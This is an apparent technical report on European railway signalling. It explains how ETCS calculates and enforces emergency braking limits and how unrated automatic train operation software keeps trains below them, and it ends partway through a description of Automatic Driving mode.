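# Automatic train driving without a safety rating under certified ETCS protection

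## Train protection, automatic driving and safety ratings

Automatic train operation (ATO) equipment applies power, coasts, brakes and stops the train at the right place along a platform in place of the driver, and on some trains it also works the doors. Metros have used it for decades. Europe's main lines are now adopting a common version, which may drive only where a second system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), supervises the train's speed and position and can brake the train on its own. Suppliers build ETCS to the highest safety rating in the railway standards, while the ATO equipment has no safety rating.

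ETCS, ATO and the railway radio network together form the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) publishes the ERTMS technical documents jointly with UNISIG, a consortium of signalling suppliers, and the ERTMS Users Group, an association of railways. The European Commission makes them binding by regulation.

### Movement authorities and ETCS

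Steel wheels grip steel rails weakly, so trains need a long way to stop. A train that runs at speed v and slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 0.7 metres per second squared, that is about 1.4 km from 160 km/h and about 5 km from 300 km/h. Drivers cannot reliably see that far ahead, and they cannot steer around an obstacle. Someone else therefore has to establish that the track is free before the train enters it, and give the driver permission to run up to a stated point. This permission is called a movement authority. On a conventional line, coloured signals beside the track convey it.

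A movement authority depends on several systems, including the interlocking, the trackside equipment that locks the points in position and blocks conflicting routes. According to the ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), the interlocking and the traffic management system are responsible for a safe route, the interlocking and ETCS together keep trains apart, and ETCS authorises the movement and keeps the train to a safe speed.

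Train protection guards against a driver misreading a signal or braking too late. The onboard ETCS computer stores the train's maximum speed and braking performance. It measures the distance travelled and corrects its position estimate at each balise, a transponder fixed between the rails. It uses the movement authority and a description of the track ahead to calculate the permitted speed at each point (the next section gives the braking curves), and it applies the brakes if the train exceeds that speed.

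The trackside can deliver the authority in more than one way, and the ETCS levels name the differences. The European Commission, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), sets out the current scheme:

- In level 1, trackside equipment translates the state of the conventional signalling into a standard message, and balises pass it to the train at fixed places. A train that has just passed a balise keeps its old authority until it reaches the next one, even if the line ahead has cleared in the meantime. Railways can shorten the wait with "infill", a cable loop or a radio link that sends the update early.
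- In level 2, a trackside computer called the Radio Block Centre sends authorities by radio and can extend them as the line clears. The balises then serve mainly to tell the train where it is.

Older documents also mention a level 3, in which onboard equipment confirms that the train has left no wagons behind. The Commission now counts this as part of level 2 and requires the confirmation only where the trackside needs it.

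### Automatic driving and the four grades

ATO also has a trackside part and an onboard part. The trackside part sends the train a Journey Profile, which lists the route, stops, times and any temporary restrictions, and Segment Profiles, which describe the track's gradients, curves, speed limits and platforms. The onboard part, which this report calls the driving function, uses these to calculate the speed that will keep the timetable with the least energy, and commands traction and brakes accordingly. ERA's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023), known as SUBSET-125, requires the driving function to stay within the limits that ETCS imposes.

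ETCS works without ATO and has protected trains driven by people for years. According to the ERTMS Users Group, however, ATO can drive only in areas where ETCS is guaranteeing the safe movement of the train.

Railways use four grades of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the driver's job the equipment takes over. The table combines ERA's definitions with the Users Group's allocation of tasks.

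| | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Non-automated | Semi-automated | Driverless | Unattended |
| Staff on the train | Driver in the cab | Driver in the cab | Attendant | Nobody competent to operate the train |
| Driving between stops | Driver | ATO | ATO | ATO |
| Safe speed | ETCS | ETCS | ETCS | ETCS |
| Obstacles and people on the track | Driver | Driver | External system or ATO | ATO or external systems |
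| Doors and boarding | Driver or platform staff | Driver, platform staff, ATO or external systems | Attendant, platform staff, ATO or external systems | ATO or external systems |

The safe speed row is the same for every grade of automation. The row below it changes between GoA2 and GoA3 because there is no longer a driver watching the track ahead.

A grade describes how a train is being operated, so one train can run at different grades on different parts of a line. If an attendant on a GoA3 train takes over the driving, the grade falls to GoA2 or GoA1 while the attendant drives. At GoA2, only the driver can engage automatic driving, and must first check that it is safe to start, for instance that passengers have finished boarding and that nothing blocks the line. The driver then watches the track and takes over when something goes wrong.

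The Commission's 2026 regulation sets binding specifications for ATO "up to Grade of Automation 2", and the ERTMS Users Group marks its requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 as for information only. According to the group's page *Automatic Train Operation*, at the end of 2023 specifications up to GoA4 went to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, for further development. That work includes Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), which covers hazards from failures of the ATO modules themselves.

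### Safety integrity levels

Railway engineers rate a safety function by how rarely it may fail dangerously. The European standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 express this as a tolerable functional failure rate, the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, and sort the rates into four safety integrity levels (SIL). The right-hand column below converts each level's range of rates into the average time between dangerous failures of a single unit running continuously.

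| Rating | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| Basic integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more | 11 years or less |

ETCS is at the top edge of the first band. The European Commission sets a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for random failures of the onboard equipment that let a train exceed the speed or distance limits given to ETCS, and the same rate for such failures of the trackside equipment.

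A rate as low as 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is sensible for a fleet, even if it looks absurd for one train. Suppose a country runs 5,000 trains for 4,000 hours a year each, or 20 million train-hours a year. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the onboard units would produce one dangerous failure every 50 years on average, compared with 200 every year at 10⁻⁵.

The rates apply to random failures, such as a component that burns out. A programming mistake is present in every copy of the software, and its rate cannot be worked out from component data. For design errors, each SIL therefore sets requirements for how people work. Higher levels have stricter requirements for specification, testing and the independence of the people who check the result, and meeting these requirements accounts for much of the expense of a SIL 4 system.

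Basic integrity is the current name for what most engineers still call "SIL 0". The older name misleads because it sounds like a score of zero, when it means that nobody makes a safety claim for the function. An unrated driving function may run for years without a dangerous fault, but the railway's safety case still must not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, because no one has assembled the evidence for a lower rate.

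The lack of a safety rating does not release the supplier from ordinary care. The railway software standards also set development practices for basic-integrity software, though lighter ones. The ERTMS Users Group wants the reliability, availability and maintainability of ATO to comply with EN 50126. In the 2026 regulation, the Commission applies its reliability and availability provisions to ATO but reserves the safety provisions for train protection. It also requires a risk assessment of every signalling subsystem, whether or not the subsystem has a safety rating. Suppliers have a commercial reason for care as well, because a driving function that keeps stopping short of the platform delays the trains behind it, even if it never endangers anyone.

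### The division of labour

In SUBSET-125, ERA writes that ATO provides "a set of non-safety functions" for speed control, accurate stopping, doors and other tasks of the driver. ETCS continues to keep the train safe where speed and distance limits are concerned, and other safety-rated systems contribute as well. ETCS supervises only how fast and how far a train goes. Other systems or people have to check that the doors are shut and that nobody is on the track, and a later section covers who is responsible for this.

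The ERTMS Users Group makes this principle a rule for designers. Because ATO "is not a safety critical system", they must assign any safety requirement that arises from its operation to another system, such as ETCS or the train control and management system (TCMS), the train's own computer network. The group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) repeats the rule as a numbered requirement for all four grades of automation, although the railways have so far agreed only the first two.

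ATO is classed as "non-safety" because the safety duties are assigned to other systems, not because engineers found its failures to be harmless. If an analysis shows that a fault in the driving function could injure people, the rule forbids giving that function a higher safety rating. Designers must instead find another system that protects against the fault. ATO can therefore go without a rating only where other systems reliably protect against its dangerous faults.

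ERA forbids ATO from commanding the emergency brake. It also requires that a brake command from the driver or an onboard safety system take precedence over an ATO command, and that ATO be unable to apply traction while the emergency brake is on. ERA assigns the last two requirements to the installation in the train. The specification calls them exported constraints, meaning conditions that one system needs and another must fulfil.

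These provisions come from version 1.0.0 of SUBSET-125, dated July 2023, which ERA limited to GoA2 and to ETCS levels 1 and 2. Version 1.1.0 is now in force, according to ERA's *CCS TSI Appendix A*, the list of mandatory specifications. The regulation above this specification makes the same division between ETCS and ATO. In the amended text, in force since May 2026, the Commission lists safety among the essential requirements for onboard and trackside ETCS functions. For the ATO functions it lists technical compatibility and no safety requirement, and it describes ETCS as providing the train protection that enables ATO.

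### Reasons for the split

ERA and the Users Group separate certified protection from unrated driving without giving reasons. They name benefits of automatic driving (more trains on the same track, better punctuality, lower energy use), but a SIL 4 driving function could deliver these too. The usual engineering reasons for leaving the driving function unrated are cost, speed of change and freedom to choose suppliers. The official documents indirectly support some of these reasons.

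The best-supported reason to leave driving software without a safety rating is that it can be changed faster. Under the European Commission's regulation, anyone who changes the design of ETCS must follow a formal risk management process, and an accredited body must independently assess how they applied it. Driving software is likely to change often, because the Users Group requires suppliers to adapt the traction, coasting and braking commands to each type of train, and operators will want to adjust them for comfort, energy use and slippery rails. These changes are easier to make outside the certified system. The reduction in work is probably smaller than the words "no safety rating" suggest, because the Commission also requires a risk assessment for ATO.

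The Users Group asks that railways be able to replace any ATO component with another company's, built to the same interface specifications, and to run trains with one company's ATO on track equipped by another. Standard interfaces make this possible with or without a safety rating. With a rating, however, someone would also have to pay to establish whether each new combination is still safe.

ETCS already had to protect trains against the errors of human drivers, whom no one can certify to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Drivers get tired and misjudge distances, and ETCS brakes a train that is going too fast, whatever the reason. Replacing the driver with a computer leaves that task almost unchanged, so the railways could rely on their existing safety argument for speed and distance when they added automatic driving. That argument does not cover the rest of the driver's work. For example, ETCS never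 supervised the lookout for people on the line, so the driver was the safeguard against hitting them.

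## How ETCS computes and enforces the braking limit

ETCS must command the train's emergency brake early enough for the train to stop in time even when the brakes perform worse than usual. Several times a second, the onboard computer calculates how far the train would run if the emergency brake came on at that moment, and compares the result with the distance left. Chapter 3.13 of the ETCS system requirements specification (SUBSET-026) defines the method.

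Early versions of the ETCS specification did not define a common braking algorithm, so each supplier wrote its own, according to ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020). Identical trains could therefore need different braking distances if their ETCS units came from different suppliers. Agreement on a common algorithm took more than ten years. Older national systems had combined the safety margins for the train and the track, often inseparably. European law makes different companies responsible for trains and track, so the new algorithm had to show how much of the margin each company controls.

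### Position and speed

Onboard sensors, typically tachometers on the axles and a radar pointed at the track, measure speed and distance travelled. Wheels slip under power and slide under braking, so the position estimate drifts until the next balise corrects it. The handbook for ERA's braking curve calculator (ERA, 2024) uses the error that the specifications allow, which is 5 m plus 5% of the distance run since the last balise. A train 1 km past a balise may therefore be 55 m further along than its computer estimates.

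For the emergency brake, the computer measures the remaining distance from the furthest point that the front of the train could have reached, called the max safe front end. After 1 km without a balise, this shortens the usable track by up to 55 m. Railways can recover most of that distance by placing balises shortly before the points where trains have to stop.

The speed estimate has an error too. ERA's examples use an allowance of 2.98% at 160 km/h (4.8 km/h) and 2.58% at 300 km/h (7.7 km/h). The computer adds this allowance to the estimated speed before it calculates the emergency limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so adding 3% to the speed adds about 6% to the distance.

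### Speed limits and targets

Several speed limits can apply at the same place: the line's own limit, a temporary restriction around track works, a lower limit for heavy axles, and the maximum speed of the train itself. The computer takes the lowest limit at each point along the route, which produces a series of steps called the most restrictive speed profile. A higher limit takes effect only once the rear of the train has left the slower section, so a 400 m train must run 400 m past the end of a restriction before it may accelerate.

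Where the speed limit is constant and no lower limit or end of movement authority lies ahead, ETCS only has to check the train's speed against the limit, and it brakes if the train exceeds the limit by more than a few kilometres per hour. It needs a braking calculation for each point where the speed profile steps down or the movement authority ends. The specification calls these points targets.

The movement authority ends at a signal or marker board, where the driver should stop. Railways often keep a stretch of track clear beyond it, before the points or train that could cause a collision. The far end of that stretch is the supervised location, which ETCS must not let the train pass, and ETCS calculates emergency braking to that location. If the railway keeps no such stretch clear, the supervised location is where the movement authority ends.

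### The assured deceleration

The stopping distance v²/2a is only as good as the value of a. ETCS uses a deceleration that the train can achieve with a stated confidence, which is well below what it achieves on an ordinary day. It calculates it as

A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d)

where v is the speed, d is the place on the track, A_brake_safe is the deceleration that the brakes assure, and A_gradient is the effect of the slope, positive uphill and negative downhill.

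A_gradient equals g × s / (1 + m), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, s is the slope, and m is an allowance for the rotating wheels and motors, which make the train behave as if it were heavier. If nobody has entered a value for m, the computer uses a high one uphill and a low one downhill, so that it never overestimates how much a climb helps braking or underestimates how much a descent hinders it. When a long train lies across several slopes, the computer uses the least favourable one. With m at 5%, a descent of 10 in 1,000 reduces deceleration by 0.093 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance of a train with an assured braking deceleration of 0.7 m/s² by 15%.

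The brake term starts from measured performance and reduces it twice:

A_brake_safe = A_brake_emergency × K_dry × [K_wet + W × (1 − K_wet)]

- A_brake_emergency is the nominal deceleration at each speed, with every emergency brake working and under reference conditions that ERA prescribes. The prescription stops countries from hiding margins in the nominal figure.
- K_dry reduces it for the spread of performance on dry rails, which depends on variation in pads and cylinders, the reliability of the parts and the number of independent brake units. Engineers derive it by simulating a very large number of brake applications with random variation.
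- K_wet reduces it for rails with poor grip. Its value comes from track tests of the wheel slide protection, the system that stops braked wheels from locking.
- W is a weighting from 0 to 1. At 0 the full wet-rail reduction applies, and at 1 none of it does.

The train operator is responsible for the two K factors, because they describe the train. The infrastructure manager chooses W and the confidence level at which the computer reads K_dry. The levels run from 50% to 99.9999999%, the highest of which corresponds to one failure in a billion brake applications. The trackside sends both choices to the train as part of the "national values", the ETCS parameters that each railway sets for its own network. The confidence level applies only to the brakes, and ERA warns against confusing it with the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour required of the ETCS equipment.

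The reductions can be large. Jost's *Gammamodelle BR430* (2023) gives the figures for a Stuttgart commuter train that Alstom is equipping with ETCS and ATO. Each unit is 69 m long, and operators can couple two or three together. The nominal deceleration is 1.01 m/s² between 120 and 140 km/h in every case, and K_wet is 0.89. The table uses the default national values in ERA's handbook, which are the strictest confidence level and a W of zero. The last column gives the distance from 140 km/h to a stop on level track with the brakes already fully on, calculated from Jost's figures for each speed band.

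| Units coupled | K_dry | Assured deceleration, 120–140 km/h | Stop from 140 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.51 | 0.46 m/s² | 1,720 m |
| Two | 0.71 | 0.64 m/s² | 1,235 m |
| Three | 0.78 | 0.70 m/s² | 1,124 m |
| Nominal, no reductions | 1 | 1.01 m/s² | 780 m |

ETCS has to assume that a single unit needs more than twice its nominal braking distance. This is probably because a short train has few independent brake units, so it loses a large share of its braking when one part fails. Jost's figures fit this explanation. When the accepted risk tightens from one in 10,000 to one in a million, K_dry falls from 0.85 to 0.61 for one unit, but only from 0.90 to 0.85 for three.

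The risk that the infrastructure manager accepts affects the stopping distance as much as the train does. If the Stuttgart railway accepted a one in 10,000 chance that a single unit would brake less well than assumed, the stop from 140 km/h would shorten from 1,720 m to about 1,030 m with the same brakes.

Neighbouring countries can use different values in the braking calculation, which causes problems at borders. DB InfraGO, the German infrastructure manager, describes a train that is braking correctly in one country when it receives the stricter values of the next. The calculated limits drop at once, so the train can go from below the permitted speed to above the emergency limit with no warning in between. ETCS then stops it although the driver has done nothing wrong.

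On stretches where the infrastructure manager forbids special brakes, such as magnetic brakes that press on the rail, the computer switches to a second set of braking figures that excludes them. Where someone has reported slippery rails, it caps the brake term, by default at 1.0 m/s² for passenger trains with a brake that does not rely on wheel grip and at 0.7 m/s² for the rest. The cap does not affect a train whose assured figure is already lower, such as the single Stuttgart unit.

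### Trains described by a brake percentage

The method above suits trains of fixed composition, which ETCS documents call gamma trains, because their operators can test the brakes in advance and store the results on board. BSI's *Railway applications. Braking. Definition of ETCS brake curve parameters for Gamma trains* standardises how operators derive these brake figures.

A locomotive hauling a different set of wagons each day has no stored deceleration curve. The staff who prepare it work out a braked weight percentage instead: they add up the braked weights marked for the vehicles and divide by the weight of the whole train. The driver or preparer enters that number, and the onboard computer converts it into a deceleration curve and a brake build-up time. These are called lambda trains, after the symbol λ for the percentage. The brake term becomes

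A_brake_tuned = A_brake_converted(λ) × Kv_int × Kr_int

where A_brake_converted is the output of the conversion, Kv_int is a correction that varies with speed and type of train, and Kr_int is a correction for train length. A third factor, Kt_int, stretches the build-up time. The infrastructure manager sets all three.

ERA acknowledges several weaknesses in this method. The International Union of Railways (UIC) validated the conversion against a large set of braking tests, but ERA describes the resulting curves as mathematical artefacts without physical meaning. The corrections let an infrastructure manager fit the curves to its existing signals, and nobody has quantified how reliable they are for a given train. One set of corrections has to serve every train with the same brake percentage, so the manager may need to set them for the one that brakes worst. The railways could not agree on default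 values for the corrections. The conversion is valid only for speeds up to 200 km/h and brake percentages between 30 and 250.

ERA gives the example of a three-coach train running at 160 km/h down a gradient of 10 in 1,000. If ETCS used stored curves, it would command the emergency brake about 1,530 m before the supervised location. If it used the brake percentage, it would do so about 360 m earlier, at about 1,890 m.

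### The emergency brake deceleration curve

From A_safe the computer builds the emergency brake deceleration curve (EBD), the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time with its brakes fully on. It starts at the supervised location, where the speed must be zero, and works backwards. Within a stretch where A_safe is constant, the speed at a distance x before the end of the stretch follows from

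v² = v_end² + 2 × A_safe × x

where v_end is the speed at the end of the stretch. Wherever the slope changes, or the speed enters a band with a different brake figure, a new stretch begins with a new value of A_safe. The curve is therefore a chain of parabolas, flatter where the assured braking is weak.

A speed reduction works the same way, except that the curve ends at the lower speed instead of zero. The curve reaches that speed slightly past the start of the restriction, because ETCS also tolerates a small excess over the lower limit before it commands the emergency brake.

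### The emergency brake intervention limit

ETCS must command the emergency brake before the train reaches the EBD, because the motors may still be pulling and the brakes need time to take effect. It does so at the emergency brake intervention limit (EBI). ERA treats the EBI as a location that depends on the train's current speed, the last point at which the command is still early enough. The EBI can equally be read as a speed at each location, which is more convenient for describing a limit that the driving function has to stay under.

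Brake force rises gradually, but the computer simplifies this by assuming no force for an "equivalent build-up time", T_be, and full force from then on. T_be is 1.1 seconds for the Stuttgart train and 3.5 seconds for ERA's three coaches. On long freight trains it can exceed 15 seconds, because the brake signal travels along the train as a drop in air pressure.

During T_be the train keeps going. If it is running steadily or slowing, the calculation assumes that its speed stays constant until the brakes take hold. If it is accelerating, the calculation assumes that the acceleration continues, as Marek, Myslivec and Drapal (2020) explain. The distance before the supervised location at which ETCS commands the emergency brake is then

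D_EBI = D_EBD(V + A_est × T_be) + V × T_be + ½ × A_est × T_be²

- V is the estimated speed plus the allowance for measurement error.
- A_est is the measured acceleration, or zero if the train is not accelerating.
- D_EBD(…) is the braking distance, read off the EBD, for the speed in the brackets.

This is a simplified form. The specification divides the brake build-up into the time before the motors stop pulling and the time after, because traction can accelerate the train only in the first part. The train operator supplies the figure for how long the motors take to stop pulling. Jost gives 0.5 seconds for the Stuttgart train, and Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, gives 1.2 seconds for another.

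Suppose a train's estimated speed is 160 km/h and the allowance for error is 4 km/h. The track is level, the assured deceleration is 0.7 m/s² at all speeds, and full braking begins after a 5-second delay.

1. The speed for the calculation is 164 km/h, or 45.6 m/s.
2. From that speed, the EBD needs 45.6² / (2 × 0.7), or about 1,482 m.
3. In the 5 seconds before full braking, the train covers another 228 m.
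4. ETCS therefore commands the emergency brake about 1,710 m before the supervised location.

Position error adds to this distance. If the train passed its last balise 1 km ago, its front may be 55 m further on than estimated, so the command comes when the estimated position is still 1,765 m away. If the train were accelerating at 0.3 m/s², the command would come about 100 m earlier. Without the 4 km/h allowance, it would come 77 m later. A setting in the national values lets trains omit this allowance, but it is off by default.

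The 5 seconds are an assumption about hardware that ETCS does not control. UIC's *Emergency Brake Valves Performance on ERTMS Lines* describes a project that began because the requirements did not guarantee that the valves through which ETCS applies the emergency brake would act as fast as the calculation assumes. If they act more slowly, the train stops further on than predicted, by about 46 m for each extra second in the example.

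### The limits a driver meets first

Drivers rarely reach the EBI, because ETCS prompts them several times before that point. The distances below are for 160 km/h. The middle column continues the worked example, using ERA's fixed times of 9 seconds from the indication to the permitted speed limit and 4 seconds from there to the EBI. The right-hand column shows a sample run of a different train, taken from ERA's handbook. On that train, ETCS also controls the service brake, the ordinary brake that drivers use.

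| Limit | What happens when the train reaches it | Worked example | ERA's sample run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display invites the driver to start braking | 2,288 m | 1,745 m |
| Permitted speed | The display shows an overspeed if the driver has not slowed | 1,888 m | 1,364 m |
| Warning | A warning sounds | 1,799 m | 1,275 m |
| Service brake intervention | ETCS applies the service brake | Not used | 1,186 m |
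| Emergency brake intervention | ETCS applies the emergency brake | 1,710 m | 1,098 m |

The service brake limit is optional. It is set far enough ahead of the EBI for the service brake to take effect, which avoids the wear that an emergency stop causes to the train and track. The trackside must also permit its use during braking to a target, and ETCS suppresses it when ATO is driving.

Only the EBI protects the train. The earlier limits exist for the driver's comfort and smooth running, and the times used to calculate them are ergonomic choices with no confidence level. Replacing the driver with ATO removes most of the need for these limits but does not reduce the need for the EBI.

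After the train passes the EBI, the infrastructure manager's national values also determine whether ETCS holds the emergency brake until the train stops or releases it as soon as the speed is back within the permitted limit.

The prompts take up track. ERA works through several realistic trains, all on a descent of 10 in 1,000:

| Train | Speed | Emergency brake command | Indication |
|---|---|---|---|
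| High-speed train | 300 km/h | 6,430 m | 7,513 m |
| Three coaches, stored curves | 160 km/h | 1,529 m | 2,107 m |
| Three coaches, brake percentage | 160 km/h | 1,886 m | 2,464 m |
| Fast-braking freight train, 400 m long | 160 km/h | 2,103 m | 2,961 m |
| Slow-braking freight train, 600 m long | 100 km/h | 1,531 m | 2,189 m |

The indication distance affects capacity because a following train can run undisturbed only if its authority is extended before it reaches the indication point. Otherwise, the driver sees an indication to brake. A longer indication distance therefore requires more space between trains. On a level 1 line that relies on balises alone, the railway also has to put an infill balise close to the indication point, and trains with different brakes need it in different places. A more cautious confidence level or brake correction reduces track capacity at every signal, even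 on the great majority of days, when the brakes work normally.

### The last metres before a stop

Near the end of a movement authority, the permitted speed reaches zero some way short of the supervised location, because the calculation still allows for build-up time and position error at low speed. If the supervised location is close to the signal, a train might have to stop well short of the signal. On a level 1 line, it might then never reach the balise that would give it a new authority.

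ETCS therefore uses a release speed, a low fixed speed at which the train may continue over the last stretch even if the braking curve requires a lower one. In ERA's sample run, the release speed is 30 km/h and applies from 51 m before the target. If the train then passes the end of its authority, ETCS immediately applies the emergency brake, an event called a train trip. The release speed can come from the trackside, or the onboard computer can calculate it as the highest speed at which a tripped train would still stop before the supervised location.

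While a train approaches a signal at release speed, ETCS works like many older systems, which act only once a train has passed a red signal. ERA compares the braking curve to a parachute, and such systems to a parachute that opens too close to the ground. A train at release speed needs only a short distance to stop, but protection depends on the margin beyond the signal being long enough. *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour* (Marek and Bartholomeus, 2024) presents the removal or reduction of release speeds as a possible benefit of further changes to the curves.

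### Trains that are already braking

ETCS assumes that a train's speed stays constant until the brakes take hold, so it stops some trains that would have stopped anyway. Marek and his colleagues at AŽD, a Czech signalling company, give the example of a 640 m freight train with an assured deceleration of 0.6 m/s² and a brake build-up time of 15.5 seconds. The driver is braking from 90 km/h at a steady 0.3 m/s², which would stop the train 20 m before the supervised location, but ETCS applies the emergency brake about 650 m before that location.

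The cause is the build-up allowance. At each moment the computer calculates as if the train will coast at its current speed for 15.5 seconds before braking, although the brakes are already on. The problem is smaller for passenger trains but still occurs. With the figures of the worked example and no speed allowance, a train braking steadily at 0.5 m/s² to stop 20 m before the supervised location would reach the EBI about 150 m from that location, at roughly 40 km/h.

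Marek and colleagues propose counting the deceleration the train has already achieved, or at least the part the system can rely on. The limits would then move ahead of a train that is braking hard enough. They did not take part in the discussions that produced the formulas and reconstructed them from the published specification. However, their account of the constant-speed assumption agrees with ERA's figures, in which the distance covered during build-up equals the line speed multiplied by the build-up time. Their company had seen similar behaviour in 2008, when it supplied an ATO system to work with ETCS on a Czech pilot line.

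The case for the present rule, which gives no credit for braking that someone else has commanded, is that ETCS cannot control whether that braking will continue. A driver or a faulty driving function can release the brake a second later, and the calculation will still hold. If ETCS counted the measured deceleration in full, its protection would depend partly on the equipment or person it is there to guard against, which is presumably why the AŽD engineers allow for counting only a trusted part. In 2024 the proposal was still only change request 1385, and Marek (2024), in *ETCS Braking curves*, listed it among possible improvements.

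## How the automatic driving function keeps the train below the limit

In normal running, the driving function plans a speed for every point of the journey, keeps it below the limits that ETCS enforces, and turns it into traction and brake commands. If it does this well, ETCS never intervenes.

### Journey and segment profiles

According to ERA, a train's Journey Profile lists the track segments in the order the train will cross them, and the timing points, where the timetable sets a time. Each timing point has an arrival time and a tolerance. If the train stops there, the profile also gives the departure time, the minimum length of the stop, which doors to open, and whether the front, middle or rear of the train should line up with the stopping point. The same message includes temporary conditions, such as speed restrictions, slippery stretches, limits on electric current and zones where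 ATO may not drive.

Segment Profiles hold the data that rarely change. They contain the basic description of the track, the positions of balises and tunnels, the places where certain brakes are forbidden, the stopping tolerance at each platform, and how far short of the end of a movement authority ATO should stop. Each has a version number, which shows whether a stored copy is out of date.

The trackside can update a Journey Profile during the run to change times, add or skip stops, or hold a train at a platform. The train reports its speed, position and expected arrival at the next timing point. According to *Assessment of architectures for Automatic Train Operation driving functions* (Wang, Quaglietta and colleagues, 2022), the traffic management system chooses the times at timing points so that trains do not conflict, and it uses the same timetable to have routes set ahead of each train.

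The train has two descriptions of the track, one from ETCS and one from ATO. ERA makes the infrastructure manager responsible for keeping them consistent. ATO checks its route by comparing the next group of balises that ETCS announces with the balises in its own segments. If the group is not in those segments, ATO treats this as a routing error and can no longer drive. This check does not show whether the speed limits in the two descriptions agree.

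### Three speed calculations

From the profiles and the ETCS data, the driving function calculates three speeds for the track ahead.

The first is the timetable speed, which gets the train to each timing point on time with as little energy as possible. It depends on the power available and on gradients, curves and tunnels, which affect the train's resistance. If there is time to spare, the train can run more slowly or coast with the motors off.

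The second is the highest speed at which the train can run without an ETCS intervention. ERA sets a different rule for each way in which ETCS supervises speed:

| What ETCS is supervising | Where it applies | Limit for the driving function |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling speed | Constant limit, no target close ahead | At or below the permitted speed |
| Target speed | Braking to a lower limit or to the end of authority | Below the EBI |
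| Release speed | Last stretch before a signal, where the railway uses a release speed | At or below the release speed |

The third calculation gives a braking profile that stops the train at the right place along the platform. The train should stop within the tolerance that the Segment Profile sets on either side of the stopping point. ATO disengages after the stop even if the train is outside this tolerance, as long as it is close enough to count as arrived. The driver then adjusts the train's position if necessary and engages ATO again to depart.

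ERA requires the driving function to combine these results into one operational speed profile, but does not specify how. The obvious method is to take the lowest of the three speeds at each point. Wang and colleagues call the interaction between the functions ambiguous and say that the specification leaves it to the train operator. ERA also lets the supplier choose the algorithms for the three calculations, including how far to stay below the EBI. Two trains that meet the specification could therefore brake at different places for the same signal.

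The calculations could run off the train. Wang and colleagues compare ATO with advisory systems that tell a human driver how fast to go. In the Lötschberg base tunnel in Switzerland, a central computer calculates the advice and the train only displays it, while a Swedish system calculates it on board. Wang and colleagues note that ERA chose onboard calculation for ATO without publishing its reasons. There is a strong practical case for calculating at least the second speed on board, because the limit depends on measurements that the train's ETCS computer updates several times a second.

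### Traction and braking commands

The driving function compares the actual speed with the operational profile and requests power or braking from the train. It bases its plan on the train's service brake performance, which it identifies from the ETCS train data, and reduces these requests where the Journey Profile indicates slippery rails. ERA expects suppliers to keep changes in acceleration smooth and avoid frequent switching between power and braking.

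Trains hauled by a locomotive need more care because the brakes on the wagons may take a long time to release. ERA's planning figures for release time range from 15 seconds for a passenger train with electrically controlled brakes to two minutes for a slow-braking freight train. If ATO applies power too soon, it pulls against brakes that are still on. Braking with the locomotive's motors alone pushes the wagons against each other, so ERA advises a braking force limit of 150 kN up to 30 km/h, rising to 260 kN above 60 km/h.

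### Predicting the emergency limit

ERA's *ERTMS/ATO ATO-OB / ETCS-OB FFFIS Application Layer* (2023), known as SUBSET-130, defines the data that pass between ETCS and the driving function. Every 200 milliseconds, ETCS sends the location at which it would command the emergency brake at the train's current speed. This shows how close the train is to an intervention now. To plan its braking, the driving function also needs the location of the limit at lower speeds, such as 100 km/h, but ETCS does not send it a finished speed curve to follow.

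The driving function therefore repeats the calculation from the previous section with inputs that ETCS sends. It rebuilds the EBD from the braking figures, the gradients, any cap for slippery rails, the speed limits ahead, the end of the authority and the supervised location. It then predicts the EBI for the track ahead from the EBD, the brake and traction cut-off times, the allowance for speed error, and the train's current speed and acceleration. The planned speed must stay below the predicted EBI.

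The messages can describe up to 51 changes of gradient and 50 changes of speed limit. Each message includes the position to which it refers and the time at which ETCS measured that position. The driving function can then correct for the train's movement since the measurement, which is about 9 m in 200 milliseconds at 160 km/h. ETCS also sends the uncertainty in its position estimate. The driving function uses the estimated front of the train, whereas the emergency limit depends on the max safe front end.

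ATO's prediction of the EBI has no safety role, because ETCS calculates its own EBI without using it. An error in the prediction can cause an unnecessary emergency stop or make the train run slowly, but it cannot change the point at which ETCS brakes.

ERA provides these inputs only in certain ETCS modes, including Automatic Driving (AD) mode and full supervision, the normal mode for manual driving. A train under an older national protection system needs another source for its limit. *Results of automatically stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a trial of such a train, in which a Dutch passenger train ran without a driver or passengers between Hengelo and Enschede and in the adjacent yards. Its ETCS equipment read ATB, the Dutch national signalling system, through an adapter.

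Because ETCS gives no credit for braking already under way, the EBI is an awkward curve for a train to follow. Suppose the assured deceleration a is constant, the brakes take effect after a delay T, and the allowance for speed error is zero. A train running exactly along the EBI then slows at

b = a × v / (v + a × T)

where v is its speed. This follows from differentiating the distance v²/2a + vT. With the worked example's 0.7 m/s² and 5 seconds, b is 0.65 m/s² at 160 km/h, 0.52 at 36 km/h and 0.41 at 18 km/h. A driving function that stays close to the limit has to ease the brake continuously as the train slows. If it keeps braking at the initial rate, the train falls below the limit and stops further back than necessary.

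### Automatic Driving mode

When the driver engages ATO, the driving function asks ETCS to change to AD mode. ETCS still calculates and enforces the EBI in this mode, but three things change for the driver and the train:

- While the train is braking to a target, ETCS no longer applies the service brake when the train reaches the service brake intervention limit.
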